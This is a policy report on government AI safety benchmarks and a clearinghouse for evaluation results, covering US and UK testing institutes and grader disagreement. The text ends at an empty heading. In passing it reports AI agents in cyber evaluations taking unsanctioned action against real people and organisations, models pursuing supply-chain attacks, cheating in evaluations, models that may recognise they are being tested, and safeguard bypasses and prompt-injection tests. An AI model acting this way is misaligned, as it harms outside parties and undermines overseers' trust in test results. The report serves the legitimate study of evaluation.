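# Government-backed AI safety benchmarks and a clearinghouse for evaluation results: design questions and precedents

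## What are shared safety benchmarks and a results clearinghouse, and why might a government provide them?

Companies that build advanced AI already test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a chemical weapon or break into a computer network. Two linked proposals would change how this testing works. With shared benchmarks, a public body would develop and maintain a common set of tests, so that models from different companies are tested on the same tasks under the same rules. A clearinghouse would collect the results of such tests, whoever runs them, with agreed rules on who may see how much. A government could adopt either proposal alone, by writing an official test without sharing the scores or by collecting everyone's scores without writing any tests.

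A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and its *developer* is the company or laboratory that trains it. An *evaluation* is any structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, including an expert's week-long attempt to prompt it into misbehaving. A *benchmark* is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, so that people can compare models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends automated benchmarks mainly to organisations short of time, expertise or money, and warns in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that they cannot serve every purpose of an evaluation.

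There are two kinds of safety benchmark. A high score is worrying on a benchmark that tests whether a model can carry out steps in a cyber attack, but reassuring on one that counts how often a model refuses requests it ought to refuse.

### From a test item to a shared record

An imaginary benchmark has 200 hacking tasks. In one, the model must exploit a flaw planted in a small web server to open a file containing a password. The tester gives the model a command line, a few standard tools, a paragraph of instructions and a two-hour limit. All of this is the *test setup*. The *grader* decides whether an answer passes. It can be a human expert, another AI model or, in this easy case, a ten-line program that checks the password. The model passes 124 of the 200 tasks, so its score is 62%.

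A second tester now runs the same tasks on the same model with a twenty-minute limit and reports 41%. Neither tester has made a mistake, but anyone who sees only the two percentages will suspect that one has. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a real gap of this size. LLaMA 65B, an early language model from Meta, scored 63.7 in one report and 48.8 in another on the same multiple-choice exam because the two reports used different software to put the questions to the model and score its replies. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, such choices arise at every stage of running a benchmark, which makes any two scores hard to compare.

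A *clearinghouse* collects evaluation results from many sources, puts them in a common form and passes them on under set rules. Each entry is an *evaluation record*, which contains the result and whatever a reader needs to interpret it. Batzner and colleagues already run a volunteer store of this kind, which had gathered more than 200,000 results by May 2026. Its records state who ran the test, which model they tested, how they accessed it, what settings they used and how to read the score, including whether lower is better. A record can also include the model's answer to every test item. For the hacking benchmark, such a store would keep two records, one for the 62% score with two hours and one for the 41% score with twenty minutes.

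### Incidents, software flaws and other clearinghouses

An incident database holds reports of things that went wrong in use, such as a chatbot giving someone harmful advice or an AI agent deleting a company's files. An evaluation record comes from a deliberate test and can matter even if nothing has gone wrong, because the test may be meant to find a dangerous ability before anybody uses it.

A database of software flaws also differs from a results clearinghouse. It lists defects in particular programs, which can then be patched. American usage makes the two easy to confuse. In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump told the Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. Its duties under the order do not include collecting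 models' test scores.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, uses "clearinghouse" in another sense, to mean a federal body that would accredit private auditors and assign them to developers. An older proposal from the same think tank, *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, is closer to a store of results. It would have Congress fund the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, as an "information clearinghouse" on dangerous AI capabilities.

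### The case for public provision

The argument for a government role usually starts with the fact that developers test their own models. Garcia and Siegel Singh write that AI safety claims rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or buy from vendors of their choice. That is overstated, because governments also test models, notably through the centre at NIST (CAISI until autumn 2026, CAISSI since) and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). But *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) points out that the American centre works through voluntary agreements with developers. Companies' own testing can also mislead without anyone lying, since a company can run five tests and publish only the three with favourable results. *Audit Cards* (2025) treats this kind of selective reporting as a standing risk wherever companies have a stake in the outcome. What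 governments learn also depends on what companies are willing to share. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer that will "aim to share relevant information" with authorities if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk, and finds no commitment to give the public evaluation reports.

All this is a reason for somebody other than the developer to do the marking. It doesn't yet say who.

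Developers use different tests, or run the same test in different ways. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* argues that people cite scores side by side as evidence of progress even though the methods behind them rarely match. A common benchmark with a fixed test setup would remove much of this mismatch, and a clearinghouse would at least expose it. Here too, a private body could supply either. Developers adopted MMLU, the multiple-choice exam in the LLaMA case, without any government telling them to.

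So the case for government provision rests mainly on funding. Economists call something a public good when one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else and the supplier cannot easily make users pay. A published safety benchmark is close to a public good. Suppose a good one costs $5 million and is worth $1 million each to ten parties, among them insurers, rival developers, government buyers and researchers. Its total value is $10 million, twice its cost, but no single party will pay $5 million for a $1 million benefit, and each would rather wait for another to pay. Batzner and colleagues make the same point about evaluation infrastructure generally: "no single entity has sufficient incentive to build it alone."

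The $5 million budget figure comes from *Benchmarking for Breakthroughs* (2025), an essay from the think tank IFP that calls for a federal office to commission benchmarks. The essay reports that one existing benchmark, TheAgentCompany, took 3,000 person-hours and nearly $1 million in labour. That is more than $300 an hour, so a team with lower labour costs might do it for less. Another benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, drew on a thousand contributors and a $500,000 prize pool.

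These examples support the case for government benchmarks but also weaken it. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the company Scale AI produced Humanity's Last Exam without waiting for a public office, and IFP notes that a few committed people can launch an influential benchmark. The public-good argument therefore has to be that private effort goes where there is prestige or a product to sell and leaves gaps elsewhere. IFP was thinking mostly of benchmarks that would speed up science, but its reasoning seems to apply more strongly to tests for dangerous capabilities. A developer gains customers by topping a mathematics benchmark, but very little from a rigorous public demonstration that its model can help to design a nerve agent.

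A final reason for governments specifically to provide benchmarks is that testers may need classified information to judge whether a model's advice on a weapon would work. The Federal Register text of the June order directs agencies to build a classified process for benchmarking the cyber abilities of AI models, and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models cross the threshold. Similarly, the Federation of American Scientists' memo on military AI, *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, supports testing inside the Department of Defense because outside vendors are unlikely to reproduce its classified threat models. Governments can still work with private companies. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that Scale AI published a benchmark of chemistry risks in October 2026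 through a partnership with CAISSI.

The secrecy argument is strong for tests involving weapons and cyber attacks, but it hardly applies to tests of whether a model deceives its users. It is also hard to reconcile with the public-good argument, because a classified test whose results stay classified doesn't help the insurers and researchers who were supposed to benefit.

### The case against

Much of the skill is already outside government. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), most expertise in frontier safety is inside the developers, and much of the rest is in organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio, which test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. The commentary concludes that the field lacks a system that requires and rewards independent evaluation, rather than talent. In *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (2026), Kent Walker,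 Google's president of global affairs, argues for an industry-backed organisation under federal oversight and calls this approach "nimble". Google expects such a body to move faster than traditional bureaucracy, according to New Project Media's *Google white paper outlines regulatory path for AI energy infrastructure*. Google may well be right, though the organisation would be checking Google's own models.

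Private testers also have ties to interested parties. Hatheway notes that METR gets early access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic and takes computing credits from the laboratories it works with, while outsiders without such relationships often cannot get full access. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht worries about ties between evaluation organisations and campaigners who want laws requiring evaluations. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes a pooled fund that would choose and pay the assessors, so that no company pays its own assessor. If this worked, it would address much of the public-good argument without an official test.

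Another objection is that the science of AI evaluation may be too immature for an official benchmark. NIST wrote in January 2026 that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". An official benchmark could lock in an early guess, because people write contracts and regulations around official tests and then resist changing them. NIST's later work leans away from a single test. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft method for organisations to build evaluations that suit their own aims. The objection applies far less to a clearinghouse, because one that accepts results from many different tests and keeps conflicting scores would lock in very little.

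A benchmark with official standing is also an obvious target for training. IFP observes that whenever an evaluation becomes well used, the ability it measures improves, and counts this in favour of public benchmarks. Its example is FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems on which no model scored above 2% at its launch in 2024 and the best score had reached 25% by August 2025. By September 2026 the best score was 94%, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. This effect is good for science but a problem for safety, because a developer that trains on a published test of refusals may get a model that refuses those requests and little else, and a published test of weapons knowledge could serve as a guide to what to learn.

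Governments are also not neutral, since they buy AI, promote national champions and use the technology for intelligence work. In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told its testing centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Two months later the White House announced that it had finished a voluntary testing framework, but it did not release the document or the metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The advocacy group ARI (2026) complained that month that the administration was regularly holding back frontier models based on unspecified criteria. Garcia and Siegel Singh say recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, which is partly why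 they want private auditors under public supervision. An essay on The Republic of Agora (2025) goes further, with a proposal that neither government nor business should directly control benchmarking.

Some critics object to testing regimes regardless of who runs them. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that such regimes put the burden of proof on the wrong party, because a company may carry on until someone else demonstrates a danger. An official test could make this problem worse if politicians treated a pass as proof that a system is safe. The essay notes that UK AISI says its evaluations are not comprehensive assessments of a system's safety.

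### What each side would have to show

Supporters of public provision need to identify important dangers for which nobody has built a good test or kept one up to date. So many benchmarks already exist that the general claim that public goods are undersupplied is too weak. Supporters also need a plausible account of how the government would staff the work, since nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight to the private sector, by Hatheway's figure. IFP proposes that the government commission and pay for tests and let outside experts build them, and ARC Prize Foundation's *Benchmarks Matter* likewise recommends a federal benchmarking hub that would draw on existing organisations. The hardest task is to show that a public tester would explain its methods and release results that embarrass its own government or a favoured company. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier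 AI Safety* (2026), asks for "verifiable evidence" about AI in place of "institutional faith", and a government's own test results should meet the same standard.

Opponents have to show that private testers can get full access to models without a public mandate and still publish findings that the developer dislikes. A record of faster and better tests would help their case more than a general distrust of bureaucracy. They also have to explain who would test for abilities that only people with security clearances can judge. As for the clearinghouse, the volunteer store is good evidence that published results can be collected without a government, but we can learn little from it about results that developers keep to themselves. For those results, opponents would have to explain why a company would give an unflattering score to a private body with no power to require it, and supporters would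 have to explain why a company would give one to the state voluntarily.

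## Which public bodies already test frontier models?

Five American developers voluntarily let the US government test their models, in some cases before release. The centre at NIST, which has been renamed twice, does the testing. UK AISI does similar work and publishes more of it.

### The American centre and its remit

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) opened as the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden, whose 2023 executive order led to its creation, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Late in 2024, it and its British counterpart published joint pre-deployment evaluations of OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025. Carvao (2025), writing the next day, saw its emphasis shift from safety to "secure innovation". Axios had expected the centre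 to turn towards accelerating AI, but it continued to test models.

The latest name for NIST's CAISI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), came from a rebranding of the whole technology. In September 2026, *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) described President Trump's attempt to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". An executive order implemented the change, and *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) reported on NASA's rush to update its communications and digital systems. CAISSI's documents now use "SI" instead of "AI".

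The centre's duties seem to have changed much less than its name. In 2025 SSTI, a non-profit that follows innovation policy, reprinted CAISI's task list, which opens in almost the same words as the current one. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that could threaten national security. It concentrates on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also compares American systems with those of adversaries, looks for backdoors in foreign models and helps industry write voluntary standards.

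Another duty is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This is in tension with the testing, because the same body publishes the official comparisons of American and Chinese products.

The American remit doesn't name deception, sabotage or loss of human control among the risks, though the words "such as" mean its list isn't exhaustive. UK AISI works openly on these risks. In September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The American remit also doesn't include collecting other testers' results.

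### What the developers have agreed to

In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had already signed theirs, and a spokesperson told Axios that the 2024 agreements were continuing under updated terms.

The agreements let the centre test models before and after release and do research with the developers. Developers often provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards. This matters for tests of dangerous abilities, because a model that refuses to write an exploit scores zero whether or not it could have written one. An outsider with an ordinary customer account can't easily tell whether a model can't do the task or is refusing to. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts.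 The agreements also support testing in classified environments.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that only their developers and the government had seen. Very few of the results are public. In its announcement, NIST mentioned information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements" but no duty to publish. A developer can therefore learn of a weakness, fix it and release the model without the public hearing about it. Perhaps developers would not hand over unreleased models on any other terms. Still, insurers, researchers and most buyers cannot use the largest body of American government test results.

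The model assessments in NIST's news since June 2025 all concern Chinese models, with American ones included for comparison. This is partly because the administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of frontier models from China. These assessments continued after the reported halt in June 2026 to reports on leading models. UK AISI also depends on voluntary cooperation, including with OpenAI and Anthropic, yet it has published evaluations of GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview by name.

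### The joint test of Kimi K3

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Weights are the trained numbers that make up a model, and anyone who has them can run the model and remove its safeguards. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before that date.

One of the two tests the institutes used was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The weakest attacks only reach the faulty code or crash the program. Stronger ones can read and write memory at will, then divert the program's flow, and the strongest can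 run any code on the target. The benchmark sets 16 markers along this progression, and the score is the share of them that the model reaches across all the flaws.

The other test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write.

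The comparison models were GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and a group the institutes describe only as the most cyber-capable US models. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the American average on ExploitBench.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76.2% on average |
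| Flaws on which the model ran its own code | 0 of 41 | not stated | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks in The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | not stated | 6 and 7 of 10 for the two best |

Kimi K3 never managed a full exploit of Chrome. Its 32% came entirely from the lower levels of the scoring scale, so the score does not mean that the model could break into Chrome a third of the time.

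The institutes drew 95% confidence intervals on their charts but printed no figures for them, though readers can calculate some. One complete attack in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%, and seven in ten with a rate from 35% to 93%. Those ranges overlap, so the count of complete attacks is weak evidence of a difference by itself. The gap between 0 and 20 full exploits is much harder to attribute to chance, and the average number of steps also suggests a real difference. The institutes' summary, "significantly below" the American frontier, looks right.

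The institutes called the results preliminary. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, they could run only a selection of tests, and their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability is less certain than those for other models because it rests on ExploitBench alone. The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers built in a path for the attacker. Even so, the institutes concluded from the one complete attack that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it has initial access. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. The American models were tested with their outer layer of safeguards switched off, so the results compare the models' abilities and give little indication of what a criminal could have got from each product at the time.

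The joint assessment does not mention two weaknesses. First, UK AISI had reported two days earlier that it found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, yet neither institute reported checking for cheating in Kimi K3's runs. Second, the joint assessment gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, which conflicts with a figure CAISI had published six days earlier, on 17 July. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9. The difference is more than two standard errors, and CAISI has not explained it in either document. A clearinghouse would bring this kind of conflict to light, which in this case arose within one institute using one benchmark. The difference is too small to change any conclusion about Kimi K3.

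### DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

In April 2026, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro more broadly, using nine benchmarks in cyber security, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Developers could not have trained on two of them. One was a set of reasoning puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation that only a few outside parties may have seen. The other was PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private. It tests whether a model can rewrite a program in a different programming language.

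DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old, while CAISI put it about eight months behind the frontier. V4 Pro scored 90% to GPT-5.5's 96% on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, but 44% to 78% on PortBench. These scores don't quite establish that DeepSeek trained on the public tests, because V4 Pro also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking puzzles that CAISI has made public (32% to 71%, though CAISI estimated the 32% from a subset of the puzzles). DeepSeek may instead have reported only the benchmarks that suited its model. CAISI committed to its list of tests in advance, so it could not have chosen them based on the results.

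To combine the nine benchmarks into one number, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory. It assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \delta)}}$$

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. CAISI rescales the abilities so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800, each give or take 28. The 460-point gap means about 14 times the odds, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. The result depends on what goes into the average, and CAISI chose to weight its five subjects equally.

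The GLM-5.2 assessment added tests of safeguards. The model refused most of a private set of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI used published methods of bypassing refusals. It refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for an attack without stating a criminal purpose. Its cyber safeguards would have seemed fairly strong if CAISI had used only the first set. CAISI also tested whether hostile text hidden in emails, documents and calendar entries could hijack the model. When asked sensitive questions about biology, the model answered more often than the American models did.

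CAISI reported details of its test setup that many developers' reports would benefit from including. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with the settings Z.ai recommends, after reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores to check its setup. It warned that its scores on one software benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in instructions, tools and computing budget. It also disclosed that leaving out a prompt supplied by Z.ai lowered the mathematics scores by 5–10%.

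Two governments and a rival developer published separate cyber tests of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August, within about six weeks of each other. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai. In their own tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its evaluation on 30 October and found that the model's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, as reported in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

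### Inspect, the shared testing software

These institutes can compare results partly because of Inspect, a free, open-source program for running evaluations that UK AISI released in April 2024. A user supplies the test items, a procedure for the model to follow and a rule for scoring. The procedure may be a single question or a task in which the model works as an agent, using tools over many turns. The scoring rule may check for an exact answer or have another AI model grade the work. Inspect runs the items and logs what happened, so that someone else can read the log or repeat the run.

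UK AISI has kept adding to Inspect. In November 2024 it released dozens of ready-made evaluations, and in 2025 it released a toolkit for running agents in isolated environments. A later tool, Inspect Scout, helps people search long agent transcripts.

CAISI, the American centre, uses Inspect, the British software, in its official assessments. It rewrote ExploitBench to run in Inspect and used an existing Inspect version of FrontierScience, a science benchmark from OpenAI. For tasks that need an agent, it uses one included with Inspect, a simple loop in which the model reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats. This shared use of Inspect is probably the closest thing to a common government test setup today, and it came about without a treaty or mandate.

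Testers who use the same software can still run their tests differently. Inspect can run a task with a small or large computing limit, and UK AISI has found that raising the limit changes a model's measured ability and even how fast frontier models appear to improve.

The software also doesn't make the testing safe. In 2026 UK AISI disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It later examined why one model, Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack, and in October it described changes to the security of its test environment, with more work still to do. Any public body that tests for dangerous capabilities takes on this risk too, which is a fair argument for having a few well-secured test sites instead of asking every institute to build its own.

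### Joint exercises between institutes

In November 2024, government institutes from several countries met in San Francisco and formed what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. For a first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, on tasks in several languages, and on whether it made up information that was not in a text it was given. They found that seemingly minor differences in method could change the results.

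The next exercise covered ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. Institutes translated thousands of prompts on topics such as privacy and violent crime, gave them to two open-weight models, and had both people and an AI model grade the answers. Safeguards worked better in some languages than in others. But the human and AI graders also disagreed more in some languages than in others, so the grading could account for part of any apparent difference in safety. The institutes concluded that they needed clearer instructions for graders and translations that fit the local culture.

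In July 2025 the network turned to testing agents on fraud, cyber attacks and the leaking of sensitive information. UK AISI described this exercise, too, as a way to improve testing methods, and it produced no ranking of models.

In February 2026 the network published a list of key practices for evaluation and a list of open questions, and it met in Seoul in July to continue the work. Agreement on practices is useful, and it was the sensible place to start given the results of the joint exercises. But the network does not yet have a common test that every member runs on each new model.

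Findings from the two leading institutes, CAISI and UK AISI, more or less agree, but they can look further apart because they don't always cover the same subjects. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind the frontier across five subjects. UK AISI measured only cyber ability, and reported in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro matched closed models released four to seven months before them. On cyber ability alone, CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June, similar to a model from February, a gap of four months.

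### The European Union, Singapore and China

The EU has gone furthest in giving a public body legal power to test models. Under its AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate general-purpose models or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand the access it needs. It doesn't need the developer's consent, whereas public testers in the United States and Britain do.

Singapore's institute has specialised in testing across languages and cultures, and led much of the network's work in this area. Singapore also supports a free testing toolkit called Project Moonshot, which is unrelated to Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi.

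In China, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research body, runs a safety benchmark for Chinese models. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance has worked more on international comparison. It helped to lead *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), which assessed how well 24 countries had prepared for the risks of frontier AI. Most did fairly well on institutions and worse on technical evaluation and on verifying what companies tell them. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The report recommends that governments coordinate their evaluations so that the evidence is "comparable, interpretable and reviewable", which is close to the case for a clearinghouse. The group that produced it includes Chinese state bodies, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei as well as European researchers.

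### What already exists and what is missing

A shared benchmark could build on existing work. Two governments already use free software that could run it. CAISI has private tests, and NIST has a separate programme, AITE, for tests whose items developers never receive. Developers hand over unreleased models with their safeguards turned down, which is the hardest thing for a private tester to get. The staff can work fast, judging by the week it took to assess Kimi K3. NIST is still adding guidance on method. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), CAISI asked for comments by February 2027 on how to measure uplift, the extra ability a person gains from a model's help.

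No government yet runs a fixed set of safety tests in the same way on every frontier model, including American ones, and publishes the results under each model's name. CAISI comes closest with its abilities scale, but most of the benchmarks behind that scale measure general skill in mathematics, science and programming. Its tests of safeguards are newer and much smaller, and it has no published benchmark on deception and sabotage to compare with UK AISI's work.

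The clearinghouse is further off. No public body is responsible for comparing evaluation results, or for asking CAISI why GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% one week and 24% the next. Most of CAISI's 40 or more evaluations stay inside government, UK AISI's appear in separate blog posts and papers, and Japan publishes its own. Someone who wants to know how dangerous GLM-5.3 is has to find the American, Japanese and Anthropic results separately, in two languages, and work out whether the tests measured the same thing.

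## What does a safety benchmark score measure, and how precisely?

A benchmark score is a count of the answers that a grader accepted. Most readers want to know more than that, such as whether the model would help a criminal. *Construct validity* is how well a test measures what people say it measures, so it depends on the claim. A score of 62% on a hacking benchmark can be good evidence that a model solves hacking puzzles but poor evidence of how many companies will suffer break-ins next year.

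### Refusals, dangerous abilities and behaviour as an agent

In a refusal test, the tester sends the model requests it should refuse and counts how often it complies. A model that rarely complies will probably refuse other requests worded like those in the test, but a persistent attacker may still get an answer by rewording a request or splitting it into innocent-looking parts. GLM-5.2 refused at very different rates on CAISI's two sets of cyber requests, which shows how much the wording matters. Frequent compliance doesn't prove harm, because the answers may be wrong or no more useful than what a library book offers. A model that refuses everything, including a nurse's question about overdoses, gets a perfect score.

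Tests of cyber attack abilities have a big advantage over other tests of dangerous abilities because a program can check whether the attack worked. A high score is strong evidence that the model can do the tested tasks with the tools provided. It is weaker evidence that the model could attack real targets, which have defenders and alarms. Partial marks can also mislead, as with Kimi K3's score on ExploitBench. A low score is less informative than a high one because the tester may have allowed too little time or the model may have refused to try.

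Testers can't check a model's advice on making a nerve agent by having someone follow it, so in biology and chemistry they often use written questions instead. A high score then shows that the model knows things a weapon-maker would need, but the weapon-maker may already know them and lack equipment, materials or laboratory practice. FedScoop describes DualChem, Scale AI's new chemistry benchmark, as a way to help government agencies determine a model's risk. That risk also depends on who uses the model and what they could do without it, which a score for the model alone can't measure.

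To test how a model behaves as an agent, the tester gives it a goal, some tools and an opportunity to misbehave, then searches the log for unauthorised actions. A high rate of misbehaviour shows that the model will misbehave under some conditions, but the percentage is hard to apply to ordinary use because the designers chose how tempting to make the situation. A low rate may reflect good conduct, but it may also mean that the model lacked the skill to misbehave or recognised that it was being tested.

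Average scores are a particular problem for agents because they don't show whether failures are predictable. An agent that completes 90% of its tasks may always fail the same tenth of them, or it may fail any task one time in ten. Its owner can plan around the failures only in the first case. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents research on the reliability of agents as directly relevant to NIST's benchmark guidance. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), in which European Commission researchers reviewed about 100 studies, found that benchmarks concentrate on testing text models once and neglect how models interact with people and other software.

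### The same answers under five graders

The best evidence on how much grading matters comes from an MIT experiment. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examines five published benchmarks of harmful answers. All five draw their categories of harm from the usage policies of major AI providers, so one might expect them to agree. Each consists of a set of prompts and a grader, which here means an AI model together with its marking instructions, scale and threshold for calling an answer unsafe.

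Khan and Hadfield-Menell separated these parts and ran every prompt set with every grader, for 25 combinations. They tested 13 open-weight models: four ordinary chat models, three "abliterated" models (whose refusals have been deliberately removed) and six popular models with further training, several of them for finance or medicine. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five graders marked that same answer, so differences between graders cannot come from chance variation in what the model wrote.

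On the prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, the graders produced these results, averaged over the models.

| Grader taken from | What it looks for | Answers marked unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Some level of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | A specific, convincing answer without a refusal | about 45% |
| HarmEval | Anything that raises an ethical concern | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | A high rating for breaking a written policy | about 29% |
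| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | about 12% |

A newspaper could report the top row as a scandal and the bottom row as a success. The answers were identical.

The ForbiddenQuestions grader marked nearly everything unsafe regardless of the prompts, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell dropped it from comparisons that needed to distinguish between models. They then measured how much each model's unsafe rate varied when they changed only the grader or only the prompts. The median standard deviation was 15.5 percentage points when they changed the grader and 9.9 when they changed the prompts. The grader mattered more for 8 of the 13 models, with a p-value of 0.05, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison "suggestive rather than conclusive". The gap was smaller among the ordinary chat models. None of the 13 is a frontier model, and the gap might shrink further for models that refuse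 nearly all such prompts.

Some test designs gave more consistent results. The JailbreakBench grader, which requires specific harmful details, varied least when the prompts changed (5.6 points, against about 14 for the graders from HarmEval and StrongREJECT). Graders disagreed most about answers to HarmEval's prompts, which its makers had filtered with software that detects toxic language. A request can be worded offensively without having a clearly harmful answer. A strict grader can be consistent and still miss a lot of harm, so consistency alone is a poor reason to choose one.

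Rankings varied much more among the seven models with average ranks between 5.9 and 10.5 than at the top and bottom. Google's Gemma-2 chat model was always among the three safest, and two of the abliterated models were always among the four least safe. In the middle, one finance model moved across nine places depending on the combination, and another finance model and a medical one each moved across six. A ranking from a single benchmark is least reliable for these middling models, which are the ones a buyer is most likely to need help choosing between.

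Khan and Hadfield-Menell also used a test from psychology to check whether the benchmarks agree about particular harms. If privacy is a real, measurable property, two benchmarks' privacy scores should rank the models more similarly than one benchmark's scores for privacy and for other harms do. Privacy failed this test. The average rank correlation was 0.29 between different benchmarks' privacy scores, and 0.69 between privacy and other harms within the same benchmark. Political campaigning and hate also failed. Fraud passed, with 0.84 between benchmarks and 0.81 within them. Adult content, physical harm and economic harm passed by margins below 0.01.

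Those passes are narrow. A test of fraud predicts how models will rank on another harm almost as well as a second test of fraud does. The scores may mostly reflect one general tendency to comply or refuse, in which case a table with ten separate safety grades would look more informative than it is. The analysis is exploratory, and it matched categories by their labels without checking that the prompts contained the same kinds of requests.

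Much of the disagreement came from answers that a thoughtful person could also grade as either safe or unsafe. A model might explain in general terms how surveillance cameras can expose private information, or decline a request and then discuss the subject anyway. Someone has to decide whether such answers count as unsafe. Eriksson and colleagues say that no benchmark is neutral, which matters in practice here because a public body would be making that decision for everyone.

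### When a safety score measures skill

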